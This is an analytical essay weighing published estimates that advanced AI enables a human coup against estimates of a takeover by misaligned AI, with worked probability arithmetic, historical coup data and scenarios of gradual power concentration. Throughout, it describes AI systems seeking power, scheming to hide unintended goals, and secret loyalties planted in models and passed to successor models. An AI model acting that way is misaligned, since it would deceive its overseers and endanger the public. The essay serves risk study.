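# Is a human coup using AI as likely as a takeover by misaligned AI? The estimates made since 2025

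## The two events and what it means to compare them

In August 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated that there is about a 10% chance that someone uses advanced AI to stage a coup in the United States, and roughly the same chance that AI systems take power for themselves. He gave these estimates in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research.

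Most of this debate stems from Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, studies strategic questions about the arrival of AI far more capable than people.

An **AI-enabled coup** is an illegitimate seizure of power over a country by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI that serves them. In a **misaligned AI takeover**, AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend, seize power for themselves.

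The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws much the same line between the two. He reserves "AI takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to disempower everyone else, and cases where AI has made the world too complicated for people to steer but nobody has seized power. He also describes a form of disempowerment called disenfranchisement, in which no human process shapes civilisation any longer, and he counts a single dictator's whims as a human process. The two events can therefore be told apart by who makes the decisions afterwards. If a person does, there has been a coup, even if everyone else has almost no power left.

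The test is awkward to apply if a president stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems take power from the president. Both events would then have happened, so adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one takeover. If each has a 10% probability, the chance of at least one is between 10% (if they always occur together) and 20% (if they never do).

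### Two chains with the same first step

When the report came out in April 2025, Davidson argued that the two dangers have much the same structure and broke each into three steps.

| Step | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

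Forethought uses "superhuman" to mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and breaking into computer systems. It judged the AI of April 2025 to be far short of that.

The second step on the misalignment side needs an explanation of why software would seek power, and Bales summarises the usual one. Some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Money, technology and influence help with nearly any goal, and more is usually better than less, so many such systems would try to get them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system's goals include respect for people. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to study. The coup chain needs no such explanation, because we already know that some people want power.

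Written as probabilities, each chain is a product:

P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Step 1 is the same for both events, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other. Someone who expects superhuman AI next year should give both events a higher probability over the next few decades than someone who thinks it is a century away, but that doesn't determine which event is more likely. Timing can matter indirectly, if an early or sudden arrival makes one of the later steps easier. The comparison therefore depends on steps 2 and 3.

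The parallel there is a little less neat than it looks in the table. Step 2 of the misalignment chain already includes the wish for power, but step 2 of the coup chain doesn't, since a small group might control superhuman AI for years and never try to overthrow anyone. Step 3 of the coup chain therefore includes a human decision as well as a technical and military feat. I don't think this invalidates the analogy, but it means the two chains can have quite different probabilities even though they have the same shape.

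### The vocabulary of the debate

The **equal-likelihood claim** is that an AI-enabled coup and a misaligned AI takeover have roughly the same probability. The other terms mostly describe how a small group might gain control of the AI and what the group might do next.

**Singular loyalty** means that an AI workforce or military is openly designed to obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. In the standard example, a head of state successfully insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief. A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI, to advance the interests of one person or group. Forethought imagines a chief executive who orders the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, until it reaches the systems that run weapons. **Exclusive access** means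 that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It could result from secrecy, the high cost of competing, or a government merging rival projects.

These can work together. For example, a leader with exclusive access to an AI that is excellent at strategy could ask it how to get AI systems loyal only to that leader into the army.

Who leads the coup also matters. The **company route** is a coup led from inside an AI developer, and the **head-of-state route** is a coup led by someone who already holds executive office. Forethought also lists military officials among the likely instigators. Davidson told Filan that a company has the best AI from the start but would have to hide what it was doing, while a head of state could openly demand loyal AI systems and present the demand as a proper use of authority.

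**Scheming** means that an AI pursues unintended goals while hiding them from its developers. From the outside it would look much like a secret loyalty, since in both cases the system passes its tests and conceals an aim. But a person plants a secret loyalty, while a schemer's goal arises by accident in training.

**Takeoff speed** is how fast AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them. It could take months or many years.

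**Human takeover** is the wider outcome in which a person or small group gains lasting control of a country or the world through AI. It overlaps with an AI-enabled coup, but either can happen without the other. A coup that collapses after a month does not result in a human takeover. Forethought mentions a way that a takeover could happen without a coup, in which a company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than the rest of the economy until it lawfully owns most of the country's resources and effectively becomes the government. Its analysis excludes that path, along with persuasion so powerful that people willingly hand over the government. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar has since described a still broader outcome, in which AI lets a small group amass huge unchecked power over everyone else. We should expect probability estimates for these three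 outcomes to differ.

### What a probability has to specify

An estimate such as 10% is hard to use without knowing which event it refers to, where and by what date the event would happen, and whether the estimate is conditional on superhuman AI arriving.

A coup happens in one country, while most writers picture a misaligned AI takeover as happening to all of humanity, which makes the two harder to compare. A coup in the United States must be less likely than a coup somewhere in the world, possibly much less likely. Davidson told Filan that he thinks countries like China and Russia are at very large risk because their leaders already have so much of the power. He added that in China the result might only cement the existing system, so whether it would count as a coup depends on the definition. In Forethought's view, a coup in whichever country leads in AI could end in effective control of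 the whole world. That further step is not certain, so world control through an American coup must be less likely than the coup itself.

The period an estimate covers also affects the comparison. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, while a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. Nobody expects the risk to be even, but the two estimates still imply very different levels of danger in the near term.

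Two people can also give the same probability and still disagree, if only one of them means the probability given that superhuman AI is built. Suppose Anna and Ben both say there is a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by 2055, and both think there is a 50% chance that someone will have built superhuman AI by then. Anna's 10% covers all futures, including those without superhuman AI. A coup of this kind can't happen in those futures, so she must put the chance at 20% if superhuman AI is built. Ben's 10% is the chance if superhuman AI is built, so his estimate across all futures is 5%, half of Anna's.

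Davidson's own figure has circulated in more than one form. He gave it to Filan for the United States, without a date. Three weeks earlier, he had discussed the same threat in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution reposted that interview as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), with an episode description that gives a 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years and names no country. These are quite possibly the same belief, rounded and shortened for different audiences. A reader comparing either figure with one for misaligned AI takeover has to guess the missing date or country.

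### Likelihood, badness, neglect and importance

An event's likelihood is only part of how much it matters, though people often confuse the two. It helps to separate four judgements. Likelihood is the probability that the event happens. Badness is how much harm it would do. Neglect is how little effort goes into preventing it, given the size of the problem. Importance is roughly likelihood multiplied by badness. Some writers also include neglect to estimate how much good one more person's work would do, and call the result importance "on the margin".

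Davidson has made claims of all these kinds. In April 2025 he called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected, which does not imply that the two are equally likely. In his August conversation with Filan, he said they were about equally likely. He also ranked coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance, but ahead of it on the margin. If the two are about equally likely, he must rank coups second either because they would be less bad or because one figure covers a single country and the other perhaps the whole species.

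That seems to conflict with another of Davidson's arguments. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, since people fall far short of those standards and current AI models are on the whole more patient, honest and selfless. A commenter on the forum version recalled that various people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably the better outcome in expectation. The commenter also noticed that readers were taking "might be worse" to mean "will be worse on average". Given that distinction, Davidson's positions are compatible, because he can find it plausible that a human ruler would be worse and still think AI takeover is worse on average. These arguments don't change the probability of either event.

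Neglect can outweigh a large difference in badness. Davidson has said that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the case for working on coups would be strong because so few people do. Suppose each event has a probability of 10%, and the badness is 10 for AI takeover and 1 for human takeover. The expected harm is then 1 for AI takeover and 0.1 for human takeover. If an extra researcher can remove 0.1% of the risk of AI takeover, where many people already work, or 1% of the risk of human takeover, where few do, either choice prevents the same expected harm. The real ratio between those percentages is an empirical question, and it could be quite different for different kinds of work.

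In conversation, people easily mix up how bad a coup would be with how likely it is. When Filan asked Davidson whether he thought AI-enabled coups were worse or more likely than AI-enabled terrorism, Davidson said he had not thought about that comparison in depth. He first discussed how long the effects of a coup could last, which bears on how bad it would be, and then how many people want power and will be in a position to take it, which bears on how likely it is. Both are reasons for concern, but only the second is evidence for a probability like 10%. Similarly, *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but someone could accept that ranking and still think a coup several times less likely than a misaligned AI takeover.

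## The estimates Forethought researchers gave and how they were reached

When the coup report came out in April 2025, Davidson called the danger of a coup "comparable in importance" to AI takeover. He gave no number until August, when he put the probability of each at about 10%.

### From April to August 2025

In April, Rob Wiblin interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours and asked him for the percentage chance of a coup in the United States. Davidson declined, saying any number would be made up. He said only that he wasn't confident enough to put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the country at "less than 1%". Wiblin thought it was "a fair bit higher than 1%".

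In April, Davidson said only that he would not put the probability of a coup below 1%. A few minutes earlier he had said that a coup probably won't happen, since many people share power today and nearly all of them have reason to keep it that way. His remarks therefore fit any probability between 1% and 50%, and there is no sign that he changed his mind before he gave a figure of about 10% by the summer.

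In the April conversation, Wiblin had also asked listeners to assume that developers had largely solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them intend. A misaligned AI takeover is close to impossible under that assumption. If Davidson and Wiblin still had it in mind when they discussed the 1%, their remarks were about how likely a coup is in futures where a misaligned AI takeover has already been all but ruled out.

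Davidson first gave a number in July, when Gus Docker, who hosts the Future of Life Institute's podcast, asked him about the next 30 years. In the transcript that The Cognitive Revolution published, he answers "10% or something" and adds that he is thinking about the United States, a detail the episode description left out. If he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, he would put the risk at a few percent, maybe around 2%. So he thinks AI makes an American coup about five times as likely over that period.

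His reasons were mostly about where things were heading. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, saw no interest in Washington in regulating the companies that build it, and thought the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president. He also thought that, by default, many of the warning signs he had just listed would get worse and none would get better. These signs included the gap between the leading developers and everyone else, the revenues of AI companies, and how far AI has automated the government and the military. These reasons explain why he considers the risk high, but not why he chose his figure rather than 5% or 20%.

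The 2% baseline slightly complicates the comparison with AI takeover, which has a baseline of zero because it can't happen without advanced AI. Some of the coups in Davidson's 10% might have happened anyway, but with the plotters now using AI too. If the 10% includes the whole 2% baseline, AI adds eight percentage points of coup risk and ten of takeover risk. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but it would be larger for someone more pessimistic about American politics. With a baseline of 6% and the same total, AI would add only four points of coup risk.

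When Docker then asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number. He said he couldn't rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years, a few people would control superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) a year later, and a coup would follow a year after that. He also said he wouldn't see a five-year risk at all if AI research could not speed itself up in this way.

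In August, Filan asked how high the risk was for the United States. Davidson said that if he had to pluck a number he would say 10%, but that it was "very made up". He added, unprompted, that this was also his rough probability for AI takeover and that the two were "ballpark similar". The numerical version of the claim that the two are equally likely is based on this remark.

Filan asked Davidson why the coup figure was 10% rather than higher or lower. Davidson offered to explain it either by analogy with AI takeover or for coups alone, and Filan chose coups alone. We therefore have a derivation of the coup figure but no matching one for AI takeover. The analogy would have been more useful for comparing the two, since Davidson would have had to say which steps he thought were harder for a human plotter and which for an AI.

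### Two steps at 40%

Davidson began with claims he considers fairly likely. A very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI. The government could use its monopoly on force and its national security agencies to gain a lot of control over how the companies use it. If the government doesn't try, power will stay with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. Those executives will probably want to use AI to increase their own influence, at least a little. Davidson gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said was shamelessly altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk likes.

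He then named two steps that he considers less likely. At some point an executive must decide to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and the plan must then work. Davidson wouldn't put these steps above 50%, and suggested 40% for each:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

He described the result as being in the rough range of 10%. There are two ways to get from 16% to 10%. One is to lower both steps to about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10. The other is to remember that the earlier steps are only fairly likely. If there are three of them and each has a probability of 85%, the calculation becomes:

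0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10

The second way seems closer to what Davidson had in mind, because he listed those steps first and never called them certain. Still, he was doing arithmetic aloud to show that 10% is a sensible order of magnitude, and small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If the two uncertain steps are each 30% likely, the full calculation gives about 6%. At 50% each, the highest he would go, it gives about 15%.

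The estimate also depends on how many steps the scenario is divided into. Davidson said that for the plan to work, the conspirators must get the secret loyalty into military systems and be confident that the AI isn't secretly misaligned. Someone who counted these as separate steps and gave each 40% would cut the estimate by more than half. To keep the original 40% for the pair, each would need a probability of about 63%. People who break an event into many steps often forget to raise the probability of each step, so their estimates come out too low.

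The estimate could also be too low. Multiplying the two steps is valid only if the second 40% is the chance that a coup succeeds *given that someone attempts it*. That can be very different from the chance that a coup is feasible, because people choose when to act. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson described a leader who accumulates power gradually and takes the last step only when an AI adviser offers a nearly foolproof plan. Attempts would then happen mostly in futures where they would succeed.

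Suppose a workable plan exists in 40% of futures. Executives attempt a coup in 80% of those futures and in about 13% of the others, where they misjudge their chances and fail. The overall chance of an attempt is still 40%, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.13 ≈ 0.40. But the chance of a successful coup is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, twice the 16% we get by multiplying 40% by 40%. Davidson discussed the decision to attempt a coup before asking whether the plan would work, so he probably meant the probability of success given an attempt, which is what his method requires.

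### Adding the two routes

As he finished giving his estimate, Davidson noticed that it might be too low, because its two uncertain steps describe only the company route. A head of state could also stage a coup, and Davidson told Filan that maybe one should just add the probabilities of the two routes.

He didn't give a separate probability for the head-of-state route. If we assume that it is as likely as the company route, and that the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

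P(coup) = 1 − (1 − P(company route)) × (1 − P(head-of-state route))

At 10% each, this gives 19%. At 16% each, it gives 29%. The table compares these results with Davidson's 10% for AI takeover.

| How we estimate the coup | Probability of a coup | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's stated figure | 10% | 1 to 1 |
| One route, two steps at 40% | 16% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Two routes at 10% each | 19% | 1.9 to 1 |
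| Two routes at 16% each | 29% | 2.9 to 1 |

Davidson's reasoning therefore supports estimates ranging from a coup being as likely as an AI takeover to its being about three times as likely. The 19% estimate is probably the fairest application of his method, since it includes both routes and the steps he called fairly likely.

Assuming that the routes are independent is convenient but probably wrong, because weak oversight and a hastily automated military would help both a chief executive and a president. In the extreme case, where one route is open only in futures where the other is open too, the second adds nothing and the total falls back to 10% or 16%. Simply adding the two estimates, which gives 20% or 32%, is correct if the two routes can never both succeed. That could be the case, because a president who has taken full control of the country would be unlikely to leave an AI company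 free to do the same.

The two routes may also not be equally likely. Davidson told Filan that there are considerations on both sides. The need for secrecy counts against the company route, since somebody could discover a secret loyalty years later with a new test or in old training records. If the company route has a probability of 10% and the head-of-state route 5%, the combined probability is 14.5%.

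Davidson's original 10% may also have included heads of state, since he gave it before he derived anything, in reply to a question about American coups of every kind. If so, adding a second route to the 10% would count heads of state twice. Only the number he derived afterwards, from the decisions of company executives, clearly leaves them out.

The more serious problem with the table is that Davidson examined coups closely but never broke down his figure for AI takeover, which stays at 10% in every row. If he had, he might have found that it was also too low. Misaligned AI systems also have more than one route to power. In April he told 80,000 Hours that they could turn on a country after it had automated its military, or seize power with new weapons they had built themselves. If we double the number of routes on both sides, the ratio goes back to roughly 1 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

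### One country and the whole world

Davidson's statements also differ in what they cover.

| Speaker and date | Event | Place | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, April 2025 | A tiny group seizes control | United States | None given | Not confident it is below 1% |
| Wiblin, April 2025 | The same | United States | None given | "A fair bit higher than 1%" |
| Davidson, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup | United States | 30 years | About 10% |
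| Davidson, August 2025 | AI-enabled coup | United States | None given | About 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | AI takeover | None given | None given | About 10% |

The missing dates matter less because Davidson doesn't think the risk of a coup builds up steadily. He told Docker that we will pass through a dangerous period, and that the question will probably be settled within about four years of the danger appearing, perhaps without an election in between. If AI systems then run the economy, the government and the military in a way that preserves the balance of power, a coup could become practically impossible unless most people wanted one.

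On this view, the 30-year limit matters mainly because the dangerous period might come later. If there is an 80% chance that the period falls within the 30 years, a 10% risk of a coup in that time implies an undated estimate of about 12.5%, which is the risk of a coup during the dangerous period whenever it comes. Davidson called the number made up, so the difference between 10% and 12.5% is too small to matter. The difference would be much larger for someone who expects superhuman AI to take a century.

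The coup estimate covers one country, while the AI takeover estimate covers the whole world. This difference is harder to dismiss, but we could remove it by asking about a coup in any country. Davidson told Filan that this was "worryingly likely" in countries like China and Russia, so his probability of at least one coup somewhere must be well above 10%. If it were 30%, coups would be three times as likely as AI takeover before we added any routes.

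AI takeover becomes relatively more likely if we instead compare how likely each event is to end with someone or something in control of the whole world. If an American coup has a probability of 10% and half of such coups lead to world domination, the probability of that outcome is 5%. AI takeover would then be twice as likely, not counting coups in other countries.

Davidson gave no probability for that second stage, but he told 80,000 Hours why he takes it seriously. He cited the researcher Carl Shulman's analysis that the British Empire's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, largely because of the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has about 25%. Because that share can't grow eightfold, we can instead compare the ratio of each economy's output to the rest of the world's. Britain's ratio grew by a factor of about 8.6, from 1:99 to 8:92. If America's ratio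 of 1:3 grew by the same factor, the country would have about 74% of world output.

The analogy shows that such a change is possible, though it took Britain four centuries, and producing 74% of output is not the same as having control. Davidson also told Filan that he thinks the United States is unlikely to dominate everyone else if power within it stays divided, partly because many Americans would oppose it and competing American companies would sell AI abroad cheaply. A dictator could overrule both the public and the companies, so the second stage is more likely after a coup than without one. But we don't know whether Davidson would put it at 20% or 80%, and that difference could change which event is more likely.

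### From coups to extreme power concentration

Researchers at Forethought have since paid more attention to ways that a few people could gain control without a coup. Two 80,000 Hours pages show the difference. *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a military leader or foreign government that secures the loyalty of military AI, and politicians who use AI surveillance and law enforcement to crush their opponents. Hadshar's profile, *Extreme power concentration*, includes such power grabs and adds two other processes.

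The first process is economic. If AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, its government will no longer depend on its citizens' work and will have less reason to serve them. The second process, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is people losing the ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it. For example, citizens might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them.

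Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which wins three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development. By 2035, the executives of Apex and another company could seize the council outright, but nobody in the story stages a coup because the executives don't need one. Their AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see, so the council already makes the decisions the executives want.

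She made a similar argument in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, published by 80,000 Hours, saying that gradual changes could concentrate power while people watch for military coups. In one scenario from the interview, elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People are happy because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what everyone else believes.

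Human takeover by any route must be at least as likely as human takeover through a coup, because the first includes the second. When researchers count more routes, their estimates should therefore go up or stay the same, even if they are no more worried than before.

Extreme power concentration could come about in more ways than a coup in the United States, but it is not necessarily more likely, because it also requires a group to gain more power. 80,000 Hours defines it as a situation in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No government has that much power today, so a group that overthrew one would not automatically meet the definition.

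If the chance of an American coup is 10% and half of such coups lead to extreme power concentration, coups contribute 5 percentage points to the chance of extreme power concentration. The total is 13% if all other routes add 8 points, and 7% if they add 2, so it can be higher or lower than the chance of a coup. Both results are consistent with the rule about broader events, because the new definition excludes many coups.

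Gradual concentration is also harder to forecast because it is harder to recognise. People usually notice when soldiers surround a parliament, but in Hadshar's scenario with the oligarchs, two well-informed people observing the same country in the same year could disagree about whether the event had happened. So they could give it different probabilities while expecting the same future.

80,000 Hours doesn't give a probability for extreme power concentration. It considers this outcome far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning. It still calls power-seeking AI takeover "our top rated problem". This ranking is consistent with the claim that the two are equally likely, because 80,000 Hours also considers factors other than likelihood. For instance, it warns that badly planned work on power concentration could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power or start a scramble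 for it, and it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

### The 2026 estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter that November, gives a more detailed estimate for the broader event. The author, who posts as nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future, assuming that superintelligent AI arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem.

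To reach this figure, nonplus lists the main routes and gives a probability for each, with wide ranges. The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more fine-grained gut estimates. A model like this can make someone's judgements consistent and lets readers see which one they disagree with, but it doesn't make the underlying guesses more accurate.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The author gives these less weight mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

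This is quite different from Davidson's derivation in August 2025, where the uncertain steps were about company executives, and heads of state were an afterthought. The two estimates don't contradict each other, since controlling humanity's future is much harder than staging a coup in one country. But if nonplus is right about which people are the most dangerous, Davidson worked through the less likely route and didn't estimate the probability of the more likely one.

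Adding up two separate routes also leaves out an alliance between a president and a company. If neither could seize power alone, both routes would have a low probability, but the two might still succeed together. Davidson told Docker in July 2025 that a very rich AI company might persuade the head of state to support it, but his calculation a few weeks later did not include this possibility.

The 23% can't be compared directly with a 10% chance of AI takeover, because nonplus considers only futures in which AI is aligned. To convert it, we can make the simplifying assumptions that superintelligent AI is certain to arrive this century, and that either misaligned AI takes over or developers solve alignment. If the chance of AI takeover is 10%, the chance of extreme power concentration is then 0.90 × 23% ≈ 21%, about twice as high. If the chance of AI takeover is 40%, the chance of extreme power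 concentration is 0.60 × 23% ≈ 14%, and AI takeover is almost three times as likely.

The two kinds of takeover are equally likely when the chance of AI takeover is about 19%, since 0.81 × 23% ≈ 19%. This calculation leaves out futures in which developers fail to solve alignment but AI never takes over, and futures in which a person seizes power with AI that later turns out to be misaligned. Even so, two people who accept all the author's estimates could still disagree about which kind of takeover is more likely because one is more optimistic about alignment.

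## What an AI-enabled coup requires

Davidson's estimate of the probability of a coup depends mostly on how likely someone who controls powerful AI is to attempt one, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Past coups without AI provide some evidence about both.

### Coups before AI

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were about 400 coup attempts worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, and that more than 200 of them succeeded. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. Only 12 of those successes date from 2003 or later, so Davidson's figure for the half-century is about right. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 443 successful coups and 352 failed ones between 1945 and 2023. The extra years are unlikely to explain a total almost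 twice as high, so the Cline Center probably counts more kinds of event as coups.

Roughly half of the attempts in both datasets succeeded, a little above the 40% chance Davidson gave a company's plan. But plotters mostly act when they expect to win, and few of them faced strong institutions. Forethought cites research finding that coups are rare in mature democracies and tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Powell and Thyne sorted coups by region rather than political system, so their figures can't be used to test this directly. They counted only 12 attempts in Europe, four of them successful, and Europe had dictatorships as well as democracies for much of that time.

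Even a perfect record wouldn't make the probability zero. Suppose 25 mature democracies each went 60 years without a successful coup, which gives 1,500 country-years. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) / (1,500 + 2) ≈ 0.067% a year

Over 30 years, that comes to about 2%. Davidson also put the risk of a coup in the United States without AI at around 2%, though he had current political trends in mind.

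Powell and Thyne's count also leaves out the two routes that matter most for AI. It includes only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the sitting chief executive. A president who seizes extra powers isn't removing anyone, so they struck 52 such "self-coups" from their list of candidate coups. The head of an AI company is outside the state, so an attempt by one wouldn't be included either. The count mainly measures how often people manage to turn part of a state against its leader, and AI might make that unnecessary.

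Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power are a closer precedent for the head-of-state route. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office with a strong mandate for socialist reform. Over the next 10 to 20 years, nearly all the checks on the government disappeared. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán pressured the media and changed the electoral system during the 2010s, and Davidson said in 2025 that people no longer really considered the country a democracy. He told Filan that mature democracies seem robust against military coups but much less so against this kind of takeover.

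Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how an American president could quickly gain absolute control this way, because amending the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and among the states. He thought a president might instead gain some extra power and use it to push through a careless automation of the military.

To explain why soldiers go along with a military coup, Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a contest over what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so each tries to end up on the winning side. A hated government can survive because everyone expects the rest of the army to defend it, while a small group can topple a government that most soldiers prefer if they come to believe the group has already won. Forethought gives the example of Dahomey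 (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967.

If Singh is right, a plotter wouldn't need to control a whole automated military. Davidson thinks 10% of the machines would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. How AI systems behave when they can't tell who is lawfully in charge may therefore matter as much as whom they normally obey. Singh's view also implies that automation could make coups harder. A human soldier may give in because he thinks everyone else has, but engineers could design a machine to resist an illegal seizure of power whatever the other machines do.

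### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's central argument is that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and that AI could remove that need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to guard the ministries, officials to collect the taxes and workers to keep the factories running, and each group can refuse.

The people a coup depends on can refuse to cooperate at different times. Before a coup, officers may report the plot or decline to join it. During one, troops may hesitate to fire on crowds, and the plotters can't be sure in advance that they will obey. Afterwards, the new government still needs people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it. A leader who depends on supporters also has to offer them an ideology or some other justification, which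 limits how openly the leader can grab power.

AI systems that can do all this work would remove these limits. Davidson also links the spread of democracy to the Industrial Revolution, which gave an advantage to countries with educated, free populations because such people made the economy and therefore the military stronger. If machines do the work, a country can be rich and well defended even if its citizens are neither educated nor free.

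The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it. A ruler could do without soldiers only if AI controlled robots and drones well enough to replace them, and without workers only if AI also ran most of the economy. These two conditions could be met years apart. Davidson expects that a coup in a country where only the military was automated would cause an uproar and bring the country to a halt, but that the new ruler could probably hold on because the machines would follow orders to break up protests. Seizing power therefore requires much less automation than ruling indefinitely without anyone's help.

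Even then, a dictator would probably depend on other people for a while, because somebody has to repair the robots and supply the chips. Davidson noted that only one company, TSMC, can make the most advanced chips. Its factories are mostly in Taiwan, so a new American dictator would still need people abroad to cooperate.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Each of Forethought's three risk factors lets a small group act without other people's cooperation. **Singular loyalty** removes the chance that subordinates will refuse. If a president orders human troops to close the legislature, thousands of people have to decide whether to obey. If the troops are machines instructed to put the president's orders first, whoever wrote those instructions has already made that decision.

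For an AI-enabled coup to happen, the armed forces or the government must first replace many people with AI, and the AI's designers must then let a leader's orders override the law or leave it unclear which comes first. Forethought thinks that both conditions could be met without anyone planning a coup. Designers build today's military AI to follow instructions, and the human operator is responsible for keeping within the law. Keeping that arrangement would seem natural, since people don't expect weapons to refuse orders. It is also hard to specify what AI should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal, and in a war people may not want to wait for an answer.

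Commanders might resist letting machines ever refuse orders, because an enemy could exploit any hesitation. Davidson replies that human soldiers already fight effectively and would still refuse to help with a coup, so it should be possible to build machines that do both. I find this persuasive as a claim about what engineers can build, but whether a government will ask for such machines is a political question.

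A **secret loyalty** lets someone outside the chain of command control machines that appear to obey it. Because the loyalty is hidden, that person doesn't have to persuade anyone that the machines should serve them. Someone must first be able to create a loyalty that is flexible enough to be useful, rather than a fixed reaction to a rare signal. The loyalty must also stay hidden through every later inspection, pass from one generation of AI to the next, and reach systems that control real force.

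By April 2025, researchers had produced simple versions of this kind of deception in experiments, but Forethought judged it basic and easy to discover. It expected such deception to become easier once AI does most AI research, because fewer people would be watching. Detection should improve too, so whether the deception is caught depends partly on whether inspectors have AI as good as the developer's and enough access to use it.

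**Exclusive access** gives plotters an advantage over everyone who might stop them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if a company can run 100 million copies of an AI as capable as a top human expert, its leader could divert 1% of them and have the equivalent of a million brilliant people working on a plan. The main condition is that nobody else has comparable AI, so one developer must be well ahead of its rivals, and a few people inside it must have access that their colleagues lack. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, exclusive access can be dangerous even if the state hasn't automated anything, because the group could use AI to develop and build its own weapons. That would require much more capable AI and a government that doesn't notice until it is too late.

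Anthropic's Claude Mythos became a real case in this debate in 2026. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software largely on its own, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited number of customers and to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase used the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

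One view is that Mythos made coups more plausible, since a smaller group could now disrupt a country's infrastructure at a decisive moment. Mythos also made it easier to imagine plotters breaking into automated military systems, one of the paths in Forethought's report. The opposite view is that Glasswing reduced the danger by giving defenders a head start. The drawback is that a private company decided who could use a strategically important capability and who could protect themselves against it.

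Mythos probably raised the probability of a coup only a little. Hacking can take over a military only if that military already relies on autonomous machines, and better hacking doesn't supply those. Many large organisations also had access to Mythos, and rival developers have usually caught up quickly. The episode matters more as evidence for Forethought's prediction that developers would keep their most powerful capabilities from the public for safety reasons. Restricting access to Mythos was a sensible precaution, but a future chief executive with worse motives could give the same reason for restricting access much further.

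### Military automation in 2026

Singular and secret loyalties become most dangerous when machines do the work of soldiers, so the pace of military automation matters. In the United States, it picked up in 2026. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That is almost 240 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received, though the amount Congress approves may differ from the request.

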